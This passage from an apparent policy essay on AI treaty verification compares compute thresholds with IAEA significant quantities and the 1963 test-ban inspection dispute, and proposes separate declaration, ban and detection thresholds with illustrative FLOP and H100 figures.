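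The IAEA's history gives this argument some support. Its figures were provisional and critics consider them too high, but inspectors still do useful work with them. However, the advisory group based its figures on the amount of material in a bomb, with an allowance for losses. Someone who adopts 10^25 because it is available has made no comparable estimate. An honest guess by a technical body about which runs could be dangerous would at least give critics something specific to dispute.

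### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. According to War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected how much remaining uncertainty each government would accept, not a seismological finding. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

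Even if governments choose verification numbers politically, a familiar compute threshold may not serve as well as a new number. The two sides in 1963 were bargaining over the amount of inspection, and both knew that each extra visit gave some assurance and some opportunity for espionage. A government that agrees to 10^25 FLOP without stating a detection target doesn't know how many visits it has accepted or how much assurance they will give.

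If inspectors picked sites at random from the 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, three visits a year would give them at most a 0.9% chance of choosing a particular one, and seven would give them at most 2.1%. Among the 10,000 or more data centres above 0.1 MW, seven visits would give them at most a 0.07% chance. Inspections on this scale are therefore useful only if intelligence agencies or whistleblowers have already pointed to a site, and a lower threshold requires more such leads.

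Lower thresholds also require inspectors to have more access. The essay draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access inspectors need to confirm compliance can also show an adversary where a state is weak. An inspector checking whether a cluster stayed under a limit might learn how fast a country can assemble computing power, which sites serve its military and how a laboratory organises its work. The essay calls for monitoring that provides evidence of compliance without revealing these secrets, and that lets the inspected state confirm what inspectors collected. It treats the feasibility of such monitoring against a nation-state as conjecture. A state asked to open hundreds of small sites risks exposing more secrets than one asked to open ten large ones, so it has a reason unrelated to danger to prefer a high threshold.

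### Separate numbers for declaration, prohibition and detection

A treaty could set a separate number for each purpose, as the IAEA does. It would need an estimate of the training compute at which danger can't be excluded, comparable to the amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb, and a detection target below that estimate. Cochran and Paine's argument about multiple sources applies to compute too, since a state could combine a hidden cluster with time on a declared one. The ban could start below the detection target. Inspectors would then probably miss some violations, but those would be too small to be dangerous if the estimate was right. The declaration threshold could be lower still.

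Suppose, for illustration, that the parties' scientific advisers can't rule out a dangerous model at 10^27 FLOP. The parties then set the detection target at 3 × 10^26, the ban at 10^26 and the declaration threshold at 10^25. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the parties would have to divide every number by nine after two years to keep the same protection.

| Number | First year | H100s for a 100-day run | After two years | H100s for a 100-day run |
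|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated danger | 10^27 FLOP | 330,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 37,000 |
| Detection target | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 11,000 |
| Ban | 10^26 FLOP | 33,000 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,700 |
| Declaration | 10^25 FLOP | 3,300 | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 370 |

In the first year, inspectors would need to find a hidden site with 100,000 H100s, the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might conceal. After two years the target falls almost to the bottom of that range, where inspectors would have little chance of finding a site that a state was hiding. A state willing to spend a year on the training run could use just 27,500 H100s, even in the scheme's first year. So the scheme would protect the parties for a short time against a violator in a hurry, and less well against a patient one, unless chip tracking improved quickly.

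That result is discouraging, but a single borrowed number would hide it. If a treaty banned training above 10^25 without setting a detection target, the smallest run inspectors could reliably find would still be about thirty times the limit, on the same evidence. The parties might assume that a clean report meant no one had exceeded 10^25. With a stated target, they would know that a clean report ruled out only runs above 3 × 10^26, and they could decide whether that was enough.

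Existing national figures fit best as the lowest threshold in this scheme. In the example, 10^25 is the declaration threshold. Companies already have definitions and a reporting procedure for it, and a mistake mostly means extra paperwork. The treaty would have to extend the duty to declare to defence ministries and count related runs together, as the IAEA's rules do with shipments. The American 10^26 could serve as the ban in the first year, but only because it happens to be below the detection target in this example.

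Publishing a gap between the ban and the detection target could invite cheating, because a state would know that it could train with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and probably escape notice. But the ban would still give other parties grounds to act if a defector or an intercepted message revealed the run, and the state couldn't rule that out. The parties could also publish the ban and keep inspection plans confidential. The IAEA publishes its significant quantities but keeps its approach for each state and its annual inspection plan internal.

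More numbers also mean more to negotiate, and in 1963 a disagreement over one number helped prevent a treaty. The IAEA's agreements, in which states agreed on the aim of detecting "significant quantities" in good time and left the figures to technical advisers, may offer a way around this. A treaty on AI could fix the ban in its text and require an expert body to set the detection target and revise it every year.

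Cochran and Paine's complaint shows the risk of this approach. Once inspectors have a figure they can meet, budgets and facilities adjust to it, and everyone involved has a reason to defend it. If an expert body found that the dangerous amount of compute was less than inspectors could detect, it would face strong pressure to leave its estimate unchanged. Requiring it to publish both the size of run it considers dangerous and the smallest run inspectors could reliably find would make that harder. If the second figure were larger, governments would know that they couldn't rely on inspections to protect them.
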